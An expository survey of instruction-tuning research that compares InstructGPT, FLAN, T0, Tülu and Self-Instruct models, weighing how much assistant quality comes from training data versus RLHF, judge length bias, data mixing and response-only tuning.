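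The models trained on the FLAN and T0 data both beat plain GPT-3 on OpenAI customers' prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues went too far in concluding that the data were not diverse enough to improve performance on those prompts. OpenAI was more careful in its announcement, writing that mostly academic data does not fully represent how people use deployed models.

### How much came from the data and how much from RLHF

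The SFT model falls between the FLAN-tuned model and InstructGPT in quality. It was trained on contractors' demonstrations instead of the academic examples used for the FLAN-tuned model, and InstructGPT is roughly the SFT model with RLHF added. The win rates can therefore give an estimate of how much each change contributed.

Percentages cannot simply be added, because a win rate can't go above 100%. Log-odds can be, under one assumption. For a win rate p, the log-odds are

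L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If each model has a single quality score, and the log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their scores, then the gap from FLAN to InstructGPT is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Training the reward model relies on the same assumption about individual answers. The table counts a tie as half a win for each side.

| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds |
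|---|---|---|
| SFT over FLAN-tuned | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| SFT over T0-tuned | 73.2% | 1.00 |
| InstructGPT over SFT | 73.4% | 1.02 |
| InstructGPT over FLAN-tuned | 78% | 1.27 |
| InstructGPT over T0-tuned | 79% | 1.32 |

In the FLAN comparison, changing the data raised the score by 0.86, and moving from SFT to InstructGPT raised it by 1.02. In the T0 comparison, the two gains are almost equal. On this reading, better data and RLHF contributed similar amounts.

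The unrounded values of 0.86 and 1.02 add up to about 1.87, which predicts that contractors would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 87% of the time. In the direct comparison, however, they preferred it 78% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if all three figures are off by their full margins of error in the direction that narrows the gap, the prediction falls only to 84% and the observed rate rises only to 82%. T0 shows the same mismatch, with a predicted rate of 88% and an observed rate of 79%.

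One likely reason is that a single quality score describes these models badly. On some requests, such as naming the programming language of a piece of code, all the models may give the same answer, making the contractor's choice nearly random. Suppose this happened on 40% of requests and the gaps added up exactly on the rest. InstructGPT's predicted win rate over the FLAN-tuned model would then be 79%, about what OpenAI observed, and the data would still account for 44% of the total gap.

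Other explanations would make the split less even. Contractors may have judged different pairings by different criteria. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. It answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result and listing the factors involved. A terse model might win on a question like that and still lose badly on a request for a story.

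If the direct comparison is the better measure, the total gap is 1.27. Taken at face value, the SFT-over-FLAN figure leaves 0.41 of that for RLHF, while the InstructGPT-over-SFT figure leaves 0.25 for the data. The data's share could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to two thirds. The win rates do show that both the data and RLHF helped. The SFT model beat the FLAN-tuned one without any reinforcement learning, so RLHF is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model by a wide margin.

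### The requests and the judges

The test prompts, like most of InstructGPT's training prompts, came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model. That model was closely related to the SFT model, and customers had been learning what to ask by using it. People whose requests it handled badly may have reworded them or given up. The resulting prompts favour SFT and InstructGPT over the models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0.

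The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers. This matters less for judging which model was the better assistant, since such a test should use requests like the ones people send to assistants, than for any claim that OpenAI's data is better in general. The early customers were not representative of the public, either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards their networks.

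OpenAI also tested its models on prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3. These were often unfinished texts, such as a numbered list of boys' names that stops after the second. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 stayed about the same on these prompts. But the published ratings of the FLAN and T0 models come only from prompts sent to InstructGPT, so this test doesn't show whether their deficit would have been smaller on other kinds of prompts.

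OpenAI's judges came mainly from the team of contractors that had written the demonstrations and ranked the answers for the reward model. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce answers these contractors would rank highly and SFT to imitate their demonstrations, while the FLAN-tuned model had neither kind of training. If the contractors' tastes were unusual, this would have inflated SFT's lead over the FLAN-tuned model, and InstructGPT's lead even more.

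OpenAI checked for this by hiring a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same two vendors but had not taken the screening test. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team did, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often (77%, against 73% for the original team).

OpenAI also split its original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' rankings at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. They were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were in the training data. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to new contractors too.

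These checks make it unlikely that the team's personal tastes explain InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, but they did not cover the FLAN or T0 models. Neither check would detect a preference that contractors share, such as a liking for full sentences, because OpenAI recruited the second group from the same pool of workers. The second group would probably have judged FLAN similarly, but OpenAI did not report any such ratings.

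OpenAI's instructions to the contractors, however, probably made InstructGPT's lead look smaller than it would have been under a consistent standard. The contractors were told to put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. InstructGPT was therefore trained to a slightly different standard from the one used to judge it, while a model that answers in a few words has fewer chances to write something false or harmful.

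### What else changed between SFT and InstructGPT

The estimate for RLHF has a more serious problem, because OpenAI also changed the source of the requests when it added reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote 89% of the requests in the SFT data, while customers wrote 80% of those used to train the reward model and all of those used in PPO. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more customer requests than the SFT model was, and the test consisted of customer requests.

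The length of the prompts shows how different the sets were:

| Set of prompts | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|
| SFT training | 283 |
| Reward model training | 64 |
| PPO training | 62 |
| Test | 49 |

Many of the contractors' prompts were long because they contained several worked examples. A typical test prompt was a short request without worked examples. The SFT model had therefore trained mainly on prompts unlike those in the test, before PPO trained it further on prompts that were much closer to them.

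This makes the win rates overstate the gain from RLHF. They also understate the gain from the data, because an SFT model trained on customers' requests would probably have beaten the FLAN-tuned model more than 70.2% of the time. The data's true contribution is therefore probably larger than the 0.86 in the table, and reinforcement learning's is probably smaller than the 1.02.

OpenAI could have measured the difference by paying contractors to write demonstrations for the 31,144 customer requests it used for PPO and training another SFT model on them, but that would have been expensive. RLHF can use those requests without anyone writing answers, so its gain in the study includes this practical advantage as well as any benefit from learning from feedback.

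OpenAI also started InstructGPT's PPO training from a different model than the SFT model in the table. This starting model was trained with only two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, and 10% of its fine-tuning mix was pretraining data. More passes had improved human ratings, so it was probably somewhat weaker than the reference SFT model. If so, reinforcement learning added more to its own starting point than the 1.02 suggests, which partly offsets the effect of the customers' requests. The offset may be small, because OpenAI tried several starting models and found that the choice made little difference to the final model's quality.

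The study also lacks one of the four models needed to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of RLHF. OpenAI tested models trained on academic data without RLHF, on demonstrations without RLHF, and on demonstrations with RLHF, but it published no result for a FLAN-tuned model that then went through RLHF. The study therefore measures what RLHF adds only for a model already trained on good demonstrations.

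RLHF might have repaired most of the damage from FLAN training, though there are also reasons to doubt it. The penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting model was weak. OpenAI set its weight, β, at 0.02, and human ratings were best near that value and poor at both 0 and 2. In theory, at that weight, an answer that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of e⁵⁰ in its relative odds, which would let the reward model override almost any habit learned from the FLAN data. If so, the choice of supervised data would matter less than the win rates suggest.

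PPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. OpenAI's training run generated about 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each request. If a FLAN-tuned model replied to a request for career advice with a single phrase all eight times, PPO would have no better answer to reinforce. In that case the demonstrations would have been essential, and the data would matter more than the win rates suggest. Few-shot examples in the prompt might have led the model to give longer answers at the start, but the published study does not include such a run.

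### What InstructGPT lost on academic benchmarks

The comparison on customers' requests favoured InstructGPT. A comparison on academic tasks should favour FLAN and T0, but OpenAI did not publish one. Its benchmark results cover GPT-3 and its own fine-tuned models, but not its versions of FLAN and T0. They do show what performance on academic tasks OpenAI gave up. The table gives zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. PPO here means reinforcement learning without the extra pretraining data that OpenAI mixed in to make InstructGPT.

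| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 (reading, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion, accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| RTE (entailment, accuracy) | 56.3% | 57.0% | 70.4% | 66.8% |
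| SST (sentiment, accuracy) | 89.8% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. OpenAI called these losses an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would be less likely to adopt a method that made models worse at tasks people care about. Reinforcement learning caused only part of the losses. On DROP, supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations accounted for 12 of the 14 points that PPO lost. On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the loss came with PPO, and the pretraining data reversed much of it. Raising the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times larger did not undo the losses on DROP and SQuAD.

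Some of the loss probably comes from the form of the answers. With solved examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 69.8, and 33.3 on DROP against 35.3. The examples show the model how long and how literal an answer should be. Without them, a model trained to write for customers may phrase a correct answer in words that the reference answer lacks. The translation gap stayed at about three BLEU points even with examples.

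InstructGPT improved on some academic tests. Its accuracy on RTE, an entailment test, rose by about ten points without solved examples and by 15 with them, though these figures are imprecise because RTE has only 277 items. OpenAI also reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

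The FLAN and T0 task collections were designed for tests on academic tasks, and the results in their own papers suggest that models trained on them would have beaten InstructGPT on such tests. FLAN's wins over GPT-3 in the tests by Wei and colleagues are not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the base model and prompts were different. Tk-Instruct's win over InstructGPT on unseen academic tasks supports the same conclusion. Both groups' models did best on requests like those they had trained on, as we would expect if their training data explains the difference between them.

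## Changing only the data: the same model tuned on different instruction sets

By 2023, academic researchers had enough public instruction data to test the data explanation more cleanly than OpenAI had. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of one base model on each of twelve public datasets and compared the results. They named their best models Tülu.

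### One base model, twelve datasets

The main experiment used the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta. The researchers trained each copy for two passes through its dataset with the same settings, using only supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

Every dataset also used the same chat format, with markers for the start of the user's turn, the start of the assistant's turn and the end of the reply. Only the assistant's tokens counted towards the loss. An entailment item from FLAN therefore had the same layout as a chat message followed by a one-word reply.

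Three of the datasets consist of academic tasks. FLAN V2 is Google's expanded FLAN collection, from which the researchers drew a sample of 100,000 items. SuperNI is the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, and CoT (for "chain of thought") contains academic questions whose answers spell out the reasoning. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly from scratch, and a crowd of contributors did the same for the conversations in Open Assistant 1. Language models wrote the answers in the remaining seven, and for several of these the model had gone through RLHF.

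AlpacaEval tested open-ended ability with 805 instructions from several earlier collections. For each instruction, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, a late version of InstructGPT, and picked the better. A 50% win rate would mean GPT-4 judged the two models equally good. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average answer length (tokens) | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
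|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | – | – | not tested | 42.3% |
| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6% |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 39 | 4.2% | 49.7% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0% | 30.4% |
| CoT | Academic datasets, with reasoning | 53 | 6.0% | 44.2% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 24 | 8.4% | 46.4% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6% |
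| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 68 | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 21.9% | 43.7% |
| Open Assistant 1 | Crowd of contributors | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3% |

Of the twelve datasets, FLAN V2 gave LLaMA the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate against text-davinci-003. The tuned model lost on 97 of every 100 requests, although the training had clearly worked, since the model also improved on arithmetic word problems and on reading passages in several languages. Tuning on Open Assistant added only one point on MMLU, but the resulting model won 58.1% of comparisons.

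Every copy had the same chat format, so the format can't explain the gap between 3.2% and 58.1%. FLAN's tasks still produced an unhelpful model when laid out as conversations. This does not refute Schulman's argument for dialogue, because the Tülu team applied the format after the answers already existed, so the experiment can't show how a chat format affects the people who write demonstrations. Longer conversations did not guarantee a good assistant either. Baize averages about three exchanges per conversation, and its model won only 21.9% of comparisons.

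The amount of data explains little, since the FLAN V2 sample had nearly three times as many items as Open Assistant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the datasets ranked in almost the same order, with FLAN V2 at 3.1% and Open Assistant at 51.4%.

Dolly is harder to fit into the data explanation. People wrote its requests and answers to train an assistant, much as OpenAI's contractors did, but the model trained on it won only 13.7%, so a distinction between academic and human-written data is too crude. Dolly has fewer than half as many items as Open Assistant, and its answers are less than half as long. Its prompts are over three times as long on average (118 tokens against 35), which suggests that many include a passage for the model to work on. If so, Dolly contains more closed tasks than Open Assistant, but the experiment cannot separate the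 effect of the requests from that of the answers' length.

### Whether GPT-4 was rewarding length

The three datasets with the longest answers produced the three best models, and no other dataset's model had a win rate above 22%. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of different tokens in an answer. They then built a dummy judge that always picked the answer with more different tokens. It tended to give higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but the two sets of win rates had a nearly linear relationship, with an R² of 0.91.

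In the Tülu comparison, GPT-4 may have marked down good answers from the FLAN-tuned model because they were short. The correlation with length does not settle this, because length and quality overlap on open-ended requests. A one-line reply to someone who wants a cover letter, for example, is both short and bad. The length of the training answers does not explain everything, however. The CoT and Baize datasets have answers of almost equal length, but the models tuned on them had win rates of 6.0% and 21.9%.

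Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked out how to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its rival's. They fitted a regression to GPT-4's verdicts, in which the probability that a model beats its rival on a request x is

σ( θ + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + ψ · γₓ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over its rival, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the typical size of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps the model. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others. Setting ΔL to zero removes the length term and leaves the corrected win rate.

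To test how much length alone affected the scores, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. By then AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. The length correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF.

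Dubois and colleagues did not rescore the twelve Tülu models, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of answer length. The log-odds of winning differed by 1.8 between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers, the largest difference among the six models they tested this way. The gap between the FLAN V2 and Open Assistant models was 3.7. Adding 1.8 to the FLAN model's log-odds would raise its win rate from 3.2% to about 17%, still far below the Open Assistant model's 58.1%.

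This estimate has weaknesses. The judge and the comparison model had changed since the Tülu study, and a FLAN-tuned model may write much shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo does even when GPT-4 Turbo is asked to be concise. The regression would also have trouble separating the effects of length and quality for a model whose answers are nearly always both short and poor. Dubois and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, in which a developer deliberately truncates bad answers so that the correction attributes their poor scores to length. They adjusted the fit to attribute poor performance to the model before attributing it to length.

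The Tülu study also includes tests that do not depend on a judge's preferences. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to draw out hateful text, a classifier labelled 82.6% of the untuned LLaMA's outputs as toxic, compared with 61.4% after training on FLAN V2, 5.2% after Open Assistant and 2.5% after ShareGPT. On TruthfulQA, the FLAN V2 model gave truthful and informative answers to 33.4% of questions, against 48.6% for Open Assistant and 60.0% for ShareGPT. An assistant should avoid hateful text and common misconceptions, and longer answers give it more opportunities to fail at both. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers therefore probably exaggerated FLAN's deficit but did not create it.

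### What people thought of the answers

Before the Tülu study, several of the same researchers had run a similar experiment on GPT-3 with people as judges. *Self-Instruct* fine-tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter model on three datasets: 50,000 items sampled from T0's prompt collection, 50,000 sampled from SuperNI, and the paper's own set of about 82,000 items, which GPT-3 had written after seeing examples from 175 tasks that the researchers composed.

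The researchers then wrote 252 new instructions for things that people might want from a language model, such as help with email, social media, entertainment and programming. Without knowing which model had written each answer, two of the researchers rated it as satisfying, acceptable with minor flaws, relevant but seriously wrong, or irrelevant. Their agreement was moderate. The paper reports one rater's results and says the other's followed the same trends.

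*Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a chart of the counts, which the table converts into percentages. The table's last column gives each model's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers, on unseen SuperNI tasks.

| Model | Satisfying or acceptable | Irrelevant or invalid | ROUGE-L on academic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-3 | under 1% | 74% | 6.8 |
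| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 30% | 46% | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI data | 41% | 27% | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 64% | 10% | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 69% | 7% | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 83% | 4% | not tested |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 88% | 1% | not tested |

On academic tasks, the T0-tuned model and text-davinci-001 were within three points of each other. But on the 252 user-oriented instructions, raters accepted 30% of the T0-tuned model's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's.

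The comparison with text-davinci-001 helps in judging the role of reinforcement learning. Self-Instruct uses that version as its main point of reference because its training, supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, was closest to Self-Instruct's own. The paper notes that later versions used more data or other methods, such as PPO. If this account of OpenAI's training is right, most of the 39-point gap came from better supervised data. OpenAI had not published the training recipe for each version in detail, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

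Answers in the Self-Instruct data average 29 tokens, about as short as FLAN's 31. GPT-3 tuned on them still gave more than twice as many acceptable answers as GPT-3 tuned on T0's data, so long answers in the training data are not essential to a usable assistant. These results are hard to reconcile with the Tülu study, where LLaMA trained on Self-Instruct data won only 5.0% of its comparisons, little more than when trained on FLAN V2. The difference may come from the measure, since an answer can be acceptable and still lose to a fuller one from text-davinci-003. The base model may also matter, because the data came from GPT-3 and may suit GPT-3 better than a smaller LLaMA.

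When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on only the 175 varied tasks they had written themselves, 31% of its answers were rated satisfying, the top rating. The figure was 17% with a 50,000-item sample of T0 data and 29% with a SuperNI sample of the same size. Dolly's 15,000 items therefore seem more than enough, and its poor result is unlikely to be due to size.

However, the same research group wrote both the 175 tasks and the test instructions, which gave the Self-Instruct models an advantage. By ROUGE-L, the 175 tasks were worded more like the 252 test instructions (0.34) than like the SuperNI test tasks (0.21). The raters were also on the team that developed the method. Neither problem explains why InstructGPT did so much better than the T0-tuned model, since the researchers had no stake in either model.

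### Better than an untuned model

Google's researchers had more encouraging evidence for task collections. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung and colleagues trained Google's PaLM on the expanded FLAN data to make Flan-PaLM, then had raters compare the two models on open-ended prompts. Yi Tay relied on human evaluations of this kind when he reported that the training helped with open-ended requests. Wang and colleagues considered Chung and colleagues' evaluations too focused on factual knowledge and reasoning, and wrote that they largely neglected open-ended instructions.

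Google's evidence is compatible with the other two groups' results because it compares tuned models with untuned ones, which are easy to beat. In the Self-Instruct evaluation, raters accepted only one of the untuned GPT-3's 252 answers, against 75 from the T0-tuned copy. Anyone choosing between those two models would usually prefer the T0-tuned one, even though it failed on 70% of the instructions. OpenAI's contractors likewise rated GPT-3 higher after FLAN training, but still well below the SFT model.

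### Mixing academic tasks with open-ended data

Training on a mix of academic tasks and open-ended data produced a worse assistant than training on open-ended data alone, at least in GPT-4's judgement. Wang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both, better knowledge test scores and better conversation, by adding 215,000 examples from FLAN V2, CoT and Dolly to Open Assistant, all of them human-written data. The model trained on this mixture won 35.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, far more than the one trained on FLAN V2 alone but much less than the 58.1% won by the one trained on Open Assistant alone.

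Open Assistant supplied only 14% of the items in the mixture, but its replies are long, so by the paper's averages it accounted for roughly half of the tokens that counted towards the loss. The drop from 58.1% to 35.0% therefore happened even though about half of the training was on the better conversational data.

One likely reason is that the model learned two styles of reply from the mixture. FLAN items and Open Assistant conversations had the same layout, so the model could rely only on the wording of a request to choose between them. When a request fit either style, such as a short question about history, the model had learned from FLAN to answer in a few words and from Open Assistant to write a paragraph. The researchers did not test this explanation.

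The model tuned on the mixture did much better on the academic tests than the one tuned on Open Assistant alone. It solved 38.5% of arithmetic word problems, against 15.0%, and scored 50.2% on MMLU. The Tülu models were tuned on the same mixture plus GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. At 13 billion parameters, Tülu had a win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, below the 70.5% of the model tuned on ShareGPT alone, but it had the best average over the six measures of ability. The researchers therefore kept the academic tasks in their recommended recipe and accepted some loss in open-ended answers.

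Eighteen researchers and students also rated the models' answers to 332 instructions, 252 from Self-Instruct and 80 from another test set. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, then chose the more helpful of two. According to Wang's dissertation, they accepted 90.1% of ChatGPT's answers, 79.8% of those from the 65-billion-parameter Tülu, 72.3% from a model of the same size trained on the human-written mixture, and 68.7% from a 7-billion-parameter Tülu.

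The raters did not see any model trained on FLAN alone, so their judgments cannot confirm its 3.2% win rate, but they do help show how far to trust GPT-4's judgments. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred the large Tülu to the human-written mixture 50.0% of the time and the mixture 20.1% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Counting a tie as half a win gives Tülu 65%. GPT-4's win rates against text-davinci-003 imply 68%, under the same log-odds assumption used to compare InstructGPT with FLAN. Agreement was much worse for ChatGPT against the large Tülu, where GPT-4's win rates imply 76% for ChatGPT and the raters gave it 56%.

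The raters also found the large model trained on the human-written mixture acceptable more often than the small Tülu, although GPT-4 had given the small Tülu the higher win rate (48.6% against 43.4%). Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that pairwise preferences can hide a model's errors. Training mostly on academic tasks did not ruin the large model, since people accepted nearly three quarters of its answers.

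A separate group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), tested mixing more systematically in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They took 20,000 items each from Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and P3, the prompt collection behind T0, and trained LLaMA-2 models on every combination. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 1,180 instructions on eight skills, including factual accuracy, completeness and readability. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The coding score is the share of programming problems the model solved on the first attempt.

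| Training data | Average chat skill (0–100) | Academic benchmarks | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 58.8% | 15.4% |
| Alpaca | 64.0 | 61.0% | 15.1% |
| Code-Alpaca | 62.4 | 60.7% | 17.9% |
| P3 | 47.8 | 61.1% | 0.3% |
| Alpaca + P3 | 61.0 | 61.0% | 8.3% |
| Code-Alpaca + P3 | 58.2 | 61.9% | 18.2% |
| Alpaca + Code-Alpaca | 65.6 | 59.5% | 17.1% |
| All three | 61.4 | 61.0% | 20.2% |

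P3 alone gave by far the worst chat skills, 16 points below Alpaca. The scores for individual skills don't depend on a single overall preference. The P3 model trailed Alpaca by only about four points on logical correctness, but by 19 on completeness and 23 on insight. It also trailed by 14 on conciseness, where a judge that just liked long answers should have favoured it.

Adding P3 to other data did less damage, lowering the chat score by 3.0 to 4.2 points at this size, depending on the other data, and by less on average in the 7-billion-parameter model. The academic benchmarks hardly improved. Alpaca matched P3 on them without any academic tasks in its training data, and only the combination of Code-Alpaca and P3 did noticeably better than either.

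Self-Instruct found a similar pattern. Training its GPT-3 model on SuperNI as well raised the model's ROUGE-L score on academic tasks from 39.9 to 51.6, but the share of its answers to the user-oriented instructions that human judges rated acceptable fell from 64% to 54%.

These experiments are weak evidence about the effect of small proportions of academic data. Academic tasks made up about 80% of the items in the Tülu team's human-written mixture and at least a third of those in the P3 mixtures that Wang, Li and colleagues scored for chat skills. They also varied the proportion of specialised data, but reported the effect only on academic and coding benchmarks. Testing whether a little academic data can improve exam scores without making conversation terser would require the same experiment with chat scores, and with academic tasks as a small minority of the data.

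## Which part of the data matters: the requests or the answers

An entailment question and a request for career advice differ in what they ask for and in what a good answer looks like. Experiments that swap one dataset for another change the requests and the answers together, and usually the number of examples too. Researchers have also removed or altered one part of the data at a time, which gives a better idea of what FLAN's training lacked.

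### Training without the instructions

Fine-tuning on dozens of tasks might have improved FLAN regardless of how the prompts were worded. To check, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions. One learned from inputs and outputs alone, so a translation example was an English sentence followed by its French equivalent, with no request to translate. The other learned from inputs preceded by the name of the task and dataset. They tested both on unseen kinds of task, using FLAN's ordinary instructions.

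| Training prompts | Entailment | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Names of task and dataset | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Inputs only | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| No fine-tuning (LaMDA-PT) | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

The last row averages the paper's scores for each dataset. The comparison is rough because the researchers gave LaMDA-PT prompts designed for GPT-3, as it couldn't follow FLAN's instructions. Multitask training without instructions seems to have brought no overall gain, and training with dataset names brought about half of FLAN's gain. A dataset name at least shows whether to translate or summarize a text, which the text alone doesn't.

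Task variety also mattered more than variety in wording. With the number of task clusters fixed, training on up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results on unseen tasks by almost 10% on average.

### What tuned models take from an instruction

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that removing most of the content of the instructions did very little harm. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions, in which each item comes with a written definition of the task and worked examples. In a simplified version, they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to a list of the permitted labels and deleted most of the other definitions. Models trained and tested on this version scored almost as well on unseen tasks as models given the full definitions, with either 10 or 800 training items per task.

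Kung and Peng then kept the definitions and made the worked examples misleading. Each example had the right kind of input and answer, but the answer was wrong. With 50 or fewer training items per task, the misleading examples did almost no harm. With 200 items per task, correct examples worked slightly better.

The researchers suspected that the models were mainly learning what an answer should look like. On classification tasks, the untuned T5 gave one of the permitted labels only 27% of the time. After training on a single item per task, it did so 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the 42.6% that a program would score by picking a permitted label at random. Accuracy reached 52% with 200 items per task, so more data did teach the model something else, but most of the improvement came from learning the format.

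T0 did badly on the same test. Only 64.6% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels, and its accuracy was 34.0%, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose among the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%. T0 had therefore learned something useful about how to do the tasks, but often failed to answer in the form the prompt called for. The T0 team's own evaluation could not detect this failure on tasks with fixed answers, because T0 never had to write out an answer, as an assistant must.

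The prompts in these experiments differed from FLAN's, which may be why the results seem to conflict. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions, each prompt still contained two worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task. When they made the example misleading, they kept the definition. FLAN's stripped-down prompts had neither a definition nor examples. Together, the experiments suggest that a model needs something in the prompt that identifies the task, but not necessarily a written instruction.

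Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on varied requests with model-written answers. Without the task definitions, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 ROUGE-L, while its classification accuracy fell by only about three points. Alpaca apparently relied on the wording of a request when many kinds of answer were possible. After further training on the task collection, removing the definitions lowered its scores by only three points on either kind of task.

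### Training on answers alone

Two studies went further and removed the requests from the training data. Both call their method response tuning. It minimizes −log p(y), where y is the answer, instead of the usual supervised loss −log p(y | x), where x is the request. The model learns what answers look like in general but is not trained to match answers to requests.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained base models on only the answers from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples (Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They kept the chat format but left the user's turn empty. They compared each model with a copy of the same base model trained on LIMA's requests and answers together. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, with the correction for length. Llama-2-7B trained on answers alone won 43.3%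 of the comparisons, while the untuned model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

On the log-odds scale used earlier for OpenAI's win rates, training on the answers alone closed more than 90% of the gap between the untuned and the fully tuned models. Some answers repeat the question, which would give the model a hint about the request, but the method did not depend on them. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin by repeating the question, and editing them to remove the repetition left the result for OLMo almost unchanged. The method also did not depend on the words in the chat markers. When the researchers replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, Llama-2's win rate was 41.8%.

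An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the idea on four base models and three datasets. Three university students rated answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the table gives the share of answers rated excellent or sufficient, and GPT-4's average score for answers to a separate set of 800 instructions. The untuned model had 5% of its answers rated acceptable and an average score of 2.12.

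| Training data | Acceptable, answers alone | Acceptable, requests and answers | GPT-4 score, answers alone | GPT-4 score, requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000 items) | 97% | 99% | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Dolly (15,000) | 87% | 96% | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 87% | 93% | 3.70 | 3.88 |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model may already rank the right answer to a request above answers to other requests, but give all of these answers a lower probability than other continuations, such as another exercise in a list. They measured how often a model gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request. Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% of the time after tuning on requests and answers, so the tuning had not improved this ability.

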